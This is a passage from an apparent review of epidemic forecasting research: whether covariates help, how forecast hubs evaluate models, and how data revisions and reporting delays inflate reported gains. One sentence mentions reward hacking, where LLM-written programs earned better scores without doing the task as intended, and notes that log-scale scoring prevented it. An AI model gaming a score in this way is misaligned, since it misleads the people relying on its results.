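### Do neighbouring regions help?

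SpatialEpiBench was designed to answer this question. Adding links between neighbouring regions did not consistently improve its forecasts. The table shows the average error relative to that of a forecast that repeats the latest value, so a number below 1 means a smaller error.

| Type of data | Datasets | Univariate models | Models that link regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-era data | 12 | 1.16 | 1.82 |
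| Influenza-like illness | 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Respiratory syncytial virus | 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

During outbreaks, the models that link regions had errors up to 12% higher than those of a forecast that repeats the latest value, which always misses the rise. Their errors were higher even though data from neighbouring regions should be most useful at the start of an outbreak, when cases may already be rising there. All the models predicted too few cases during outbreaks.

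One possible explanation is that US states are too large for their borders to matter. Lyu and colleagues tested this with 295 hospital referral regions, but using smaller regions did not solve the problem. For forecasts of cases seven days ahead, the best model with links had an RMSE of 0.845, compared with 0.808 for repeating the latest value.

Lyu and colleagues then gave the task to TusoAI, an AI system that writes and tests its own forecasting code. They told it to use the borders, and it tried more than 250 ways of representing them. Its final model beat the latest value on six of the 11 datasets. When the researchers removed everything that linked regions, the model kept much of its advantage and often became more accurate.

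The version without links still used the same weights for every region. Sharing weights can also help a model learn from other places, by providing more training examples without adding inputs. The influenza model *Flusion* gained from the same kind of pooling.

Data from connected places can still improve forecasts in some settings. Admissions data from connected states improved the Omicron forecasts, and Chronos-2 did better when it forecast European countries jointly. Chronos-2 did not have to learn from a short series how to combine the countries, which may be why it gained when most networks in SpatialEpiBench did not.

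Ansari and colleagues also found that the pretrained model Chronos-2, given only past incidence, rivals a forecast hub's combined forecast for respiratory illness. Any study that adds mobility, weather or testing data to a network trained from scratch should therefore also compare the result with a pretrained model that uses only past cases.

### Calendar inputs

Calendar inputs are the only outside covariates in SpatialEpiBench. Lyu and colleagues added a correction to each forecast that depends on the target date:

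$$\tilde{y}_{t+h} = \hat{y}_{t+h} + \delta(s_{t+h})$$

$s$ is the day of the week for daily data and the week of the year for weekly data. A small neural network learns the correction $\delta$ for each region.

Adding calendar inputs lowered the RMSE by more than 20% for some pairs of model and dataset, but the paper gives no average for calendar inputs alone. The researchers also tested several other additions, such as ignoring zeros and outliers during training, and any one of these additions made a model worse more often than better. Choosing the best combination of additions for each model and dataset lowered the RMSE by 9% on average. The researchers call this figure optimistic because a forecaster would have to choose the right combination without seeing the results.

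A short history limits what a model can learn from the calendar. Each weekday occurs 11 or 12 times in 80 training days, which is enough to estimate a stable weekly pattern. But 80 training weeks include each week of the year only once or twice, so the network may fit one bad winter as if it were a seasonal pattern. Three of the daily datasets are also seven-day averages, which removes most of the weekly pattern.

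The time of year also helps more with some diseases than with others. For influenza-like illness, repeating the value from the same week a year earlier gave an RMSE of 0.82, compared with 1.08 for repeating the latest value. For deaths from pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 combined, using the year-earlier value instead of the latest one raised the RMSE from 0.58 to 1.09, probably because COVID-19 waves did not return at the same time each year.

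## What did forecasts submitted in real time show?

Forecasts submitted in real time show that COVID-19 cases were hard to predict, especially when the trend was changing. They give little evidence on whether covariates helped, because the large evaluations did not compare models by their inputs. The clearest gain from extra data came in influenza, where the best model of the 2023/24 season was trained on past seasons from two older data series.

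### Strong tests, weak comparisons

A team that submits to a forecast hub can use only the data published by that day. It can't pick an easy test period afterwards, adjust the model to the outcomes or hide a version that failed. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt and colleagues give this as a main benefit of collecting time-stamped forecasts. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* argues that a model that does well on past data must also be tested on future data before anyone can judge its value for policy. Bracher and colleagues also registered their study of forecasts for Germany and Poland in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later.

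But a hub ranking can't isolate the effect of the data each team used, because teams also differ in other ways. For example, one team may correct outliers by hand or give wider ranges than another.

Teams also skip weeks, and a team that skips the hard ones has a lower average error. Evaluators therefore compare each pair of models only on the forecasts that both submitted:

$$\theta_m = \left(\prod_{m' \neq m} \frac{WIS_m}{WIS_{m'}}\right)^{1/(M-1)}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_m = \frac{\theta_m}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

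Here $M$ is the number of models, and $\theta_m$ is the geometric mean of model $m$'s score ratios against all the others. A relative WIS below 1 means that the model did better than the flat line. The correction can reverse that comparison. In the influenza season that Ray and colleagues studied, one model submitted only 69% of the forecasts and had an average WIS of 42.6, lower than the flat line's 48.5. Its relative WIS was 1.28, which means it did worse than the flat line after the correction.

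### US case forecasts from 2020 to 2021

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead, from 26 models. Teams had submitted them to the US hub between July 2020 and December 2021.

Only seven of 22 models beat the flat line for states and territories, and 11 beat it nationally. Six beat it at both levels, including the hub's *ensemble*, which combines the submitted models. These scores average over all four horizons. Both the WIS and the reliability of the ranges were worse at four weeks than at one.

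Most models' prediction ranges were far too narrow. No model's 50% ranges, which should contain half of the outcomes, contained more than 36% of them at any geographic level. The 95% ranges contained as few as 23%.

The forecasts failed mostly when case counts were changing rapidly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories even one week ahead. Coverage was low again in later waves. In the last case forecasts that CDC published, in December 2021, case numbers in most places fell outside the 95% range at every horizon.

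Lopez and colleagues also used estimates of the reproduction number to label each week in each state as a rise, a peak, a fall or a low point. Models generally forecast too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling. They predicted a clear increase most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, so many of those predictions came too late. Models that mostly continue the recent trend would tend to make these errors.

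In rises and falls, the flat line outscored most models even though it never predicts any change. Its advantage was its wide ranges. In an invented example, a region has 1,000 cases this week and 2,000 at the target date:

| Forecast | Median | 80% range | Absolute error | WIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat line | 1,000 | 200 to 1,800 | 1,000 | 573 |
| Model that predicts a rise | 1,300 | 1,200 to 1,400 | 700 | 647 |

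The second model correctly predicts a rise and has the smaller absolute error, but it gets a worse WIS because the penalty for its narrow range outweighs the benefit of the smaller error. If mobility data were the reason it predicted the rise, a ranking by WIS would not show their contribution.

Most models also did worse, relative to the flat line, in small places than in large ones. Counts are noisier in small populations, and the claims and survey data that McDonald and colleagues tested seemed most useful when counts were noisy. The hub results do not show whether models that used such data did better than others in small counties.

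### Did the models with extra data do better?

The US evaluation does not show whether mobility, weather or testing data improved forecasts, because Lopez and colleagues did not compare scores by input. Of the 26 models, seven used mobility data, seven used COVID-19 hospitalization data and twelve used demographic data. Lopez and colleagues explain that the teams' descriptions were too short and uneven to show which features of a model mattered, and that many teams changed their methods over time.

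The most accurate model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, drew on other models and datasets, and used weights that its team set by hand each week. Any of these could explain its accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether the datasets helped. LNQ-ens1 also stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The relative WIS partly corrects for the missing weeks, but nobody knows how accurate the model would have been during those waves.

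Three models assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Only one of them, Columbia University's CU-select, was among the six that beat the flat line both nationally and for states. Three models are too few to show whether the assumption helped.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that local case counts may have improved forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions. Forecasts of deaths in the United States and of hospital admissions in France were more reliable than the US case forecasts, and the models behind them generally used local case counts. Cases are an early signal for deaths and admissions, but traditional surveillance has no equally clear early signal for cases. However, deaths also follow infection after a longer delay and change more smoothly, so the case data may explain only part of the difference in reliability. The researchers call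 for ablations on stable past data to separate such effects.

### The European hub

Sherratt and colleagues evaluated the European hub's first year of forecasts, up to March 2022, and compared 29 of the 48 submitted models with the hub's ensemble. For cases and deaths together, the individual models had a median relative WIS of 1.04, so a typical score was slightly worse than the flat line's. The ensemble had a median relative WIS of 0.71.

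The ensemble's advantage in forecasting cases shrank quickly as the horizon lengthened. Its median relative WIS rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.9 at four weeks, while for deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The 95% ranges for cases were about right one week ahead but increasingly too narrow at longer horizons.

The researchers later recombined the same models' forecasts, taking their average in one version and their median in another. The table shows each version's score relative to the flat line, averaged over all targets.

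| Weeks ahead | Cases, average | Cases, median | Deaths, average | Deaths, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Combining the same forecasts with a median instead of an average lowered the four-week score for cases by 30%, because a few extreme forecasts can distort an average. This improvement required no new data and is several times larger than the 2.5% to 10% that claims, surveys and searches typically added in McDonald and colleagues' test. If technical choices with effects this large separate the models in a ranking, a useful covariate could easily go unnoticed.

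Like the US evaluation, the European one does not group models by their inputs. Sherratt and colleagues had only short descriptions of the teams' methods and did not record whether teams changed their methods.

Vaccination, waning immunity and the Delta and Omicron variants all changed the course of the epidemic in Europe that year, at different times in different countries. Mobility data would not show any of these causes directly. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports a similar problem in early 2021. Fairly stable restrictions helped many of its 15 models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but the rebound caused by the Alpha variant in March was hard to predict.

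### Using extra data to choose between models

If different models do well in different phases of an epidemic, a covariate could help by identifying the phase. Adiga, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasting Model Performance Using Auxiliary Data Sources*, built an ensemble on this idea. It combines statistical models, neural networks and models that divide the population into groups such as susceptible and infected. In outline, the combined forecast is

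$$p(y) = \sum_k w_k(g)\, p_k(y)$$

where $p_k$ is the forecast of model $k$, $g$ is the estimated phase and $w_k(g)$ is the weight that model $k$ gets in that phase. The researchers searched several datasets for early signs of a change in trend. They selected indicators with *transfer entropy*, a measure that extends Granger's idea to relationships that are not linear. They then set the weights using past data from similar phases.

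Suppose one model forecasts 1,400 cases and another forecasts 1,100. If the indicators suggest rapid growth, and the first model has done better in such periods, it might get a weight of 80%, making the combined median about 1,340. In a plateau the weights might be reversed, giving about 1,160. The indicators only have to identify the phase, so this method does not require a precise estimate of how many cases a change in mobility, for example, will cause. But if they suggest growth just as the wave is peaking, the wrong model will get more weight.

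The new ensemble ranked second in two phases of rapid growth, when the accuracy of most hub models dropped sharply. This is encouraging because case forecasts most need to improve during rises. However, the researchers present the method as a change to an ensemble they were already running, so the ranking appears to come from a test on past waves. The ranking also doesn't show how much the indicators helped, which would require a comparison with an ensemble that estimates the phase from past cases alone.

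### Flusion and the value of older series

CDC runs an annual influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight. In 2023/24, teams submitted forecasts every Wednesday for hospital admissions in the current week and the next three weeks. *Flusion*, Ray and colleagues' model, had the best score, with an average WIS of 29.6, compared with 35.5 for the hub's ensemble and 48.5 for the flat line. Of the 27 competing models evaluated, 16 beat the flat line.

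The researchers added two older series because the national admissions data covered only one normal season. Reporting began in 2020, and there was very little influenza in the first two years. One series is the rate of admissions with confirmed influenza at selected hospitals. The other estimates the share of doctor visits due to influenza by multiplying the share of visits with flu-like symptoms by the share of influenza tests that were positive.

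Most of Flusion's accuracy came from one component, a *gradient boosting* model. This kind of model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. To make the three series comparable, the researchers converted admissions to a rate per 100,000 people, took the fourth root of every series and rescaled the values for each place. The fourth root keeps the peaks from dominating. The model then learned to predict changes:

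$$\tilde{z}_{s,l,d+h} - \tilde{z}_{s,l,d-1} = f(x_{s,l,d}) + \text{error}$$

Here $\tilde{z}_{s,l,t}$ is the rescaled value of series $s$ in place $l$ in week $t$, $d$ is the week of the forecast and $h$ is the number of weeks ahead. The latest available value is from week $d-1$. The inputs $x$ describe the recent level, trend and curvature of that one series in that one place, along with the horizon, the population, the week of the season and the distance from Christmas. The model learned a single function $f$ from all series and places, with labels identifying the series and place of each example.

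An ordinary covariate adds more inputs to each training example. The older series in Flusion instead added more training examples:

| | Doctor visits as a covariate | Doctor visits in Flusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model learns from | How past admissions and past visits together predict later admissions | How past admissions predict later admissions, and how past visits predict later visits |
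| What it needs on the forecast date | The latest admissions and the latest visits | The latest admissions |

This design avoids two problems with current covariate data: it can arrive late (latency), and its latest values can change as more reports come in (backfill). Flusion used the two older series only up to the season before the forecasts, so nothing was missing when the new season began. Ray and colleagues give this as one reason for their choice.

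The admissions counts could change after publication. In the first week, when the latest figures were tentative, the researchers combined forecasts made with and without the last value. Flusion remained the best model when they scored only forecasts whose most recent data point later changed by fewer than ten admissions.

To find out what made the difference, they reran parts of the model with the data available on each forecast date. The last column shows how often the 95% ranges contained the outcome.

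| Model | Mean WIS | MAE | Coverage of 95% ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient boosting, three series, all places together | 30.3 | 46.3 | 94.7% |
| Gradient boosting, three series, each place separately | 37.8 | 57.9 | 89.1% |
| AR model, admissions only, all places together | 39.5 | 60.0 | 91.7% |
| Gradient boosting, admissions only, all places together | 41.5 | 63.7 | 83.8% |
| Flat line | 48.5 | 67.9 | 88.8% |

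The older series lowered the gradient boosting model's WIS by 27%. They also made its ranges much more reliable, as a model trained on only one season is likely to underestimate how much seasons can differ. With admissions alone, the gradient boosting model was slightly worse than the AR model, so its flexibility helped only once it had more examples. The comparison is a true ablation, and the gain is far larger than most reported for covariates in this field. The researchers did not test the two older series separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

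They also tried correcting the older series for changes in testing and reporting. The forecasts scored better without the corrections (a WIS of 29.1, compared with 30.3), so the uncorrected data were good enough for the model to learn the usual shape of a season.

That knowledge can make forecasts less accurate in an unusual season. In early 2024, several northern states had a second peak after the one around Christmas. Early in February, Flusion predicted that admissions would keep falling in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, where they were about to rise again. The FluSight ensemble typically made the same mistake.

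Flusion's result does not directly apply to mobility, weather or testing data. The method needs series that rise and fall much as the target does, and mobility and temperature do not. It also needs data from past seasons, which COVID-19 lacked in 2020. The target was influenza admissions rather than cases, and the evidence covers only one season. Ray and colleagues expect that current values of the other influenza series would improve the forecasts further, and suggest that insurance claims or internet activity might too, but they tested neither idea.

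### Ten years of influenza forecasts

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons between 2014/15 and 2024/25. It mainly compares types of model rather than sets of input data, so it does not settle whether extra data helped.

In the six FluSight seasons when teams forecast flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than machine-learning models and transmission models. In the four later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference between the three types. The FluSight ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every season.

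Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, and this link was statistically significant in four seasons. This is another reason not to attribute a team's high rank to its data. A team that has entered for eight years has had more time to find useful data sources, but also to fix errors in its code and learn how wide its forecast ranges should be.

Results from a single season can also mislead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, a much smaller share than in Flusion's season.

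### The 2025/26 season and Google's ensemble

In 2025/26, an ensemble of models written by an AI system led the rankings for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A language model writes forecasting programs, the system scores them, and the language model writes new versions of the more promising ones. The final forecast combines several of the resulting models, which use different methods.

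According to Google Research (2026), the team began submitting influenza forecasts in November 2025, for every US state and up to four weeks ahead, and later joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs. The forecasts for all three diseases were of hospital admissions, not cases. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that by May the ensemble had the best season-averaged score for each disease.

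Nicholas Reich, who runs the public rankings for influenza and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper. Bracher and Funk, who did not take part in the project, call the live results convincing in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026), but they cite the paper by Martinson and colleagues for the ranking and present no analysis of their own for that season.

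Google's two announcements describe how the system searches for better programs but do not name the data series that the epidemic models used, so the result is not evidence for or against covariates. The ablations that Martinson and colleagues highlight concern other parts of the system. One showed that scoring errors on a logarithmic scale during the search prevented *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a better score without doing the task as intended. Another showed that an automated judge kept the programs consistent with the scientific theories they were meant to implement.

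CDC had only recently launched its RSV hub, and there was little past data to learn from, much as with influenza admissions before Flusion. The system's RSV forecasts still matched or beat the hub's ensemble.

The live season was also a fairer test than the system's earlier trial on 2024/25 data. Bracher and Funk found that almost all of the system's 11% lead over the CDC ensemble in that trial came from data revisions.

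## How do data revisions and reporting delays shrink the gain?

A covariate looks more useful in finalized data than it is on the day of a forecast, when its latest values may be missing or incomplete. In the Carnegie Mellon test of five indicators, finalized data made forecasts look up to 10% more accurate than they would have been in real time. Much of that difference came from corrections to the case counts, which affect models both with and without covariates. But one indicator lost almost all of its gain when the test used only the data available at the time.

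*Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates three meanings of the claim that an indicator "leads" cases. An *association* lead means that the two series line up in past data when one is shifted in time. A *predictive* lead means that the indicator improves forecasts for dates outside the training data. An *operational* lead means that it still improves those forecasts when the test accounts for reporting delays and data revisions. Health agencies need an operational lead, but many published studies establish only an association.

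### A late covariate loses part of its lead

If a covariate runs $L$ days ahead of cases and is reported $d$ days late, the newest value available on day $t$ corresponds to the cases of day $t + L - d$. In an example from Mellor and colleagues, an indicator with a two-week lead and a one-week delay has one week of usable lead.

Reporting delays can cancel a data source's entire lead over case counts. In Charlotte in September 2020, doctor visits for COVID symptoms led cases by three to five days, but the claims data also took three to five days to arrive. The newest value therefore reflected roughly the same point in the epidemic as that day's case count. It could still help as a second measurement of current cases, but it gave little or no early warning.

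The measured lead also depends on how a study dates its cases. Mellor and colleagues cite a study in which wastewater had a longer lead over positive tests when the tests were dated by publication rather than by sample collection. The longer lead includes the time test results took to be published. A forecaster predicting published counts benefits from that extra time, unless the wastewater results are just as slow.

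The Virginia wastewater model of Adiga and colleagues still beat ARIMA with a simulated delay of two weeks. Such a delay should have removed most of wastewater's lead over hospital admissions, so the result adds to the doubt about whether the model's advantage came from the wastewater data or from the model's structure.

### The newest values are incomplete

Insurance claims for a single day's doctor visits can take weeks to arrive, so the count of those visits is too low at first and rises as claims come in. This is the backfill described earlier. Mellor and colleagues point out that the last few days of such a series often seem to decline even when the true trend is level.

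Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021), in *Back2Future*, measured how large these revisions were in the United States. They saved weekly copies of 20 covariates and of COVID-19 deaths for the 50 states, and analysed the values for 30 weeks from June to December 2020. The covariates included mobility, testing, hospital and survey data. Their measure of the first value's error is

$$\text{backfill error} = \frac{|x_{\text{first}} - x_{\text{final}}|}{|x_{\text{final}}|}$$

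A value first reported as 223 and later revised to 404 has an initial error of 45%. The average error was 32% or more for at least half of the series, and it ranged from 1.6% for the five series that changed least to 1,743% for the five that changed most. The covariates took about four weeks on average to settle within 5% of their final values.

Even digital indicators such as mobility data had an average error of 108%. Some of these large percentages may come from dividing by numbers close to zero. Google's mobility figures, for instance, are changes from a period before the pandemic. If a reported change of 1% is later corrected to 0.5%, the error is 100%, although the correction hardly matters to a forecast.

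### Case counts change too

The case counts in the Carnegie Mellon study appeared after one day, sooner than any of the indicators. But McDonald and colleagues describe revisions to the counts as frequent and erratic, while revisions to the claims data followed a fairly regular pattern. A local authority might publish a backlog of old cases all at once or change its definition of a case. The Johns Hopkins University team that compiled the counts then tried to move the old cases to the right days. In Charlotte, a spike stayed in the published series until 19 October 2020, when a large correction removed it and also changed earlier values.

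Suppose a region with 1,000 cases a day adds 7,000 old cases to one day's count. Its seven-day average doubles to 2,000, and a model that uses only past case counts may wrongly forecast a new wave. In the finalized data, the old cases are assigned to their correct dates, so a test on those data doesn't include the spike.

A covariate that needs no correction can be especially useful on such a day. A symptom survey, for example, would show that no more people were ill than the week before. This benefit doesn't appear in finalized data, so using them can also make a covariate look less useful than it is.

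Some evidence comes from influenza. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014) estimated the US rate of flu-like illness for the week that CDC had yet to publish. They tried three inputs: CDC's past figures as first published, those figures after revision, and the first-published figures plus Twitter data. The table gives the mean absolute error for each.

| Season | Revised CDC data | First-published CDC data | First-published data and Twitter |
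| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011–12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2012–13 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2013–14 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Using the first-published figures raised the error in every season. Adding Twitter data then lowered it by 30% to 34%, which more than offset the increase in the last two seasons. The test was easier than a real forecast because Paul and colleagues cross-validated across the three seasons, so a model could be trained on a later season than the one it predicted. Data that arrive early can worsen a forecast if they are inaccurate. Adding Google Flu Trends, an estimate based on web searches that greatly overestimated the 2012–13 peak, raised that season's error from 0.30 to 0.45.

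Revisions also affect how accurate forecasts appear. Kamarthi and colleagues found that models from the US hub looked more accurate when scored against the first-published number of deaths than against the settled number. A fair test therefore gives the model only the data available when the forecast was made, but scores the forecast against settled data.

A tiny revision can matter for some forecast targets, such as the timing of the peak. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, describe a US region where the 2014/15 flu season appeared to peak in late January, at 5.22% of doctor visits. In later data, the peak was 5.25% in the week of 21 December, more than a month earlier.

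### A worked example

In this invented example, an insurance claims signal leads cases by exactly seven days. Each percentage point in the share of doctor visits that are for COVID symptoms corresponds to 100 reported cases a day a week later. The data appear four days late, and the first published value is 30% too low. Cases have stayed at 1,000 a day through today, day 0. From tomorrow they will rise by 50 a day, reaching 1,350 on day 7.

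The complete claims value is 13.5% for day 0 and 11.5% for day −4. On day 0, the newest value a forecaster can see is for day −4, and it is only 8.05% at that point (0.7 × 11.5%).

| Data behind the forecast | Claims value | Forecast for day 7 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past cases only (latest value repeated) | – | 1,000 | −26% |
| Finalized claims for day 0 | 13.5% | 1,350 | 0% |
| Finalized claims for day −4 | 11.5% | 1,150 | −15% |
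| First-published claims for day −4 | 8.05% | 805 | −40% |

In a study that used finalized data, the claims signal would appear to remove the whole error. In real time, the same model would have been less accurate than one that used only past cases, and it would have predicted a fall just before a rise. The delay accounts for the drop from 1,350 to 1,150, and the missing claims account for the further drop to 805.

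The last forecast is so poor because the model learned its weight of 100 cases per percentage point from complete values and then applied it to an incomplete one. If it had learned from first-published values, the weight would have been about 143 (100 / 0.7) and the forecast 1,150 again. Training on first-published values can therefore correct a consistent shortfall, but not recover the four days lost to the delay.

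Models trained on vintage data can still learn from more complete values than they have when forecasting. In the snapshots that McDonald and colleagues used, claims from two weeks earlier had had time to fill in but the newest had not, so each model was trained mostly on the fuller values. The companion paper on the data, *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), recommends training forecasting models on the initial versions of the data.

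### Five indicators on finalized and vintage data

McDonald and colleagues repeated their experiment with finalized data. For forecasts seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% higher on vintage data than on finalized data. The difference shrank at longer horizons, where forecasts depend less on the most recent values.

Corrections to the case counts must explain much of this loss, because the AR model was affected too. They account for the entire loss in the model with Google searches, because it used finalized search data in both runs.

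A loss that both models share largely cancels out in an ablation. Suppose the AR model has a WIS of 100 on finalized data and an indicator model has 95, a gain of 5%. On vintage data, the AR model's score rises by 8% to 108 and the indicator model's rises by 11% to 105.5, which reduces the gain to 2.4%. These scores are invented, but the increases are within the range the researchers found. A difference of three percentage points between the increases is enough to halve a gain of this size, and most of the gains in the study were small.

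The clearest case is a pair of indicators, Change symptoms and doctor visits, which measure the same thing with claims from different health systems. On finalized data, the two performed almost equally well, and Change symptoms clearly beat the AR model. On vintage data, only doctor visits still clearly beat it. McDonald and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger revisions in the Change data.

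Change symptoms seems to have failed because of a few very large errors, since it beat the AR model on vintage data when the researchers averaged scores with the geometric mean. Its hotspot predictions also held up. The researchers suggest that the hotspot model is less sensitive to jumps in its inputs because it converts them into a probability between 0 and 1.

The loss from using vintage data also depended on the task. Doctor visits lost the least of any indicator in forecasting but were among those that lost the most in hotspot prediction. A check on one task may therefore be a poor guide to another.

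### Google's lead over the CDC ensemble

A prominent AI result shows how large the effect of revisions can be. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's program-writing system on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. The forecasts covered 52 US states and territories, for the current week and the next three. For each forecast date, the system wrote and selected a model using the six weeks before it. Its average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the 29.1 of the CDC hub's ensemble.

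The system used the data available on 1 May 2025, after many of the season's figures had been corrected, whereas the ensemble's teams had submitted their forecasts each week using whatever hospitals had reported by then. Aygün and colleagues called the study rigorous and, according to the re-analysis by Bracher and Funk, attributed the lead to better predictions rather than statistical artifacts. They also wrote that they had ignored possible differences in the data available on each forecast date.

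In August 2026, Bracher and Funk concluded that these differences explained almost all of the lead. Using data the Google team had shared, they sorted 1,430 combinations of place and week by how much the most recent admissions figure later changed. A relative WIS below 1 means Google's model did better than the ensemble.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of the 1,430 cases | Relative WIS |
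| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Both sides had nearly the same information and were equally accurate where the figure barely changed, but Google's model appeared to be 31% better where it changed by more than a quarter.

Much of Google's lead over the ensemble came from a few forecasts. The nine cases with the largest revisions account for 20% of the total difference, with a mean WIS of 88 for Google's model and 189 for the ensemble. The forecasts of 28 December 2024 account for 28% of it, with means of 49 and 73, because hospital reports are especially unreliable around the holidays. In plots for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts often started well away from the corrected series, as expected if the forecasters had seen different numbers.

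Bracher and Funk did not rerun Google's system on vintage data, which would have been the most direct test. Places and weeks with large revisions might also differ in other ways. Small states, for instance, tend to have larger percentage changes. But state size is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the result was much the same when the researchers sorted places and weeks by the absolute change in admissions, which tends to put small states in the group with the smallest changes. The relative WIS was 1.01 where the figure changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25.

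Without the data advantage, Google's model roughly matched the ensemble, which Bracher and Funk still consider impressive. Its first place in the live 2025/26 season does not contradict their analysis, because a revised version of the system made those forecasts with the same data as everyone else. The 2024/25 paper also reports that 14 of the system's models beat the ensemble, but those models had the same advantage if they also used the May 2025 data.

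A simple check for this problem is to leave out forecasts whose data were later heavily revised, as Ray and colleagues did for influenza. Training on older data series still helped, so revisions are unlikely to explain the benefit.

### Why covariates can leak in the same way

Statisticians call it *information leakage* when a model receives information that did not exist on the forecast date. Google's forecasts used the corrected admissions of the past few weeks as an input, so the leak came from the target series itself and did not depend on covariates.

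Finalized covariates leak in the same way. The finalized share of doctor visits for COVID symptoms on 1 October includes claims that arrived weeks later. Test counts also change after the fact, because laboratories work through backlogs and correct their errors. In the worked example, no value for day 0 was available until day 4, and that first value was 30% below the finalized 13.5%.

Using finalized data that was not available at forecast time can bias an ablation more when the data is a covariate than when it is the case counts being forecast. Finalized case counts make the models with and without the covariate both look too accurate, so much of the error cancels when they are compared. A finalized covariate helps only the model that includes it, so the whole false advantage counts as a gain from the covariate, even if the models are matched in every other respect.

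### Archives and their limits

To test a model on vintage data, researchers need a record of every version of the data. The Carnegie Mellon group began such an archive, COVIDcast, in April 2020. By late 2021 it held more than 170 US data series from 12 sources, including claims, surveys, mobility and test results. Reinhart and colleagues explain that each value has two dates, the day it describes and the day the archive issued that version. A researcher can request the data as they stood on 28 September 2020, for example, and rerun a forecast from that day.

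Although the archive was built to prevent this problem, however, it returns the latest version of each value by default, so a researcher who downloads a series without changing that setting gets finalized data.

Many original sources keep no accessible record of their revisions, and an archive can't recover versions that nobody saved. Researchers can still imitate the reporting delay. Mellor and colleagues praise a study that did this by removing the latest four days of wastewater data to allow for laboratory work. Removing recent data reproduces the delay but not any later corrections.

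Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, points out that a pretrained model downloaded today may have been trained on later, corrected values. Using vintage inputs can't remove what the model has already learned. The safest test is therefore live forecasting, which Bracher and Funk also recommend for work with the hubs.

### How much nowcasting restores

Archives make a test realistic, but the forecaster still has incomplete data. The forecaster can ignore recent values until they are complete, which lengthens the delay, or estimate the final values of those still missing or incomplete, which adds uncertainty. Such an estimate is called a *nowcast*.

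In the worked example, the simplest nowcast divides the first-published claims value by 0.7. That gives 11.5% and a forecast of 1,150, as before. But the shortfall will not be exactly 30% every time:

| Method | Actual shortfall | Forecast for day 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowcast that assumes a 30% shortfall | 20% | 1,314 |
| Nowcast that assumes a 30% shortfall | 30% | 1,150 |
| Nowcast that assumes a 30% shortfall | 40% | 986 |
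| Waiting another week for complete claims | – | 1,000 |

The forecast of 1,314 is close to the true value of 1,350 only by luck, since the nowcast overstated the claims. Waiting for complete claims data gives the same forecast as using past cases alone, because the newest complete value would be 11 days old and come from before the rise.

McDonald and colleagues expected nowcasting to improve the models that use claims data, because late claims arrive in a fairly regular pattern. They did not test this, so their study does not show how much of the lost gain nowcasting would have restored.

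The best available estimate comes from an influenza study by Osthus and colleagues, who nowcast a missing week of the series they were forecasting instead of a covariate. CDC's figures for flu-like illness arrived about a week late, and later revisions changed some of them by up to 25%. The researchers ran three versions of the same forecasting model. One left the missing week blank, one filled it with a nowcast based on the volume of 573 flu-related Google searches, and one filled it with the true value, which no forecaster could have known at the time. The nowcasts had an average correlation of about 0.88 with the final figures.

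All three versions used vintage data and trusted a published figure more as it aged. For a figure published $n$ weeks earlier, the estimate of its final value was

$$\tilde{y} = \left(\frac{0.75}{n}\right)^2 \hat{y} + \left(1 - \left(\frac{0.75}{n}\right)^2\right) y$$

where $y$ is the published figure and $\hat{y}$ is the model's own estimate. One week after publication, the model's estimate had a weight of 56%. A week later it had only 14%.

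The test covered 25 weeks in each of five seasons, for the United States as a whole and its ten health regions. The score is the typical probability the model assigned to outcomes at or near the true one, so higher is better.

| Missing week | Average score |
| --- | --- |
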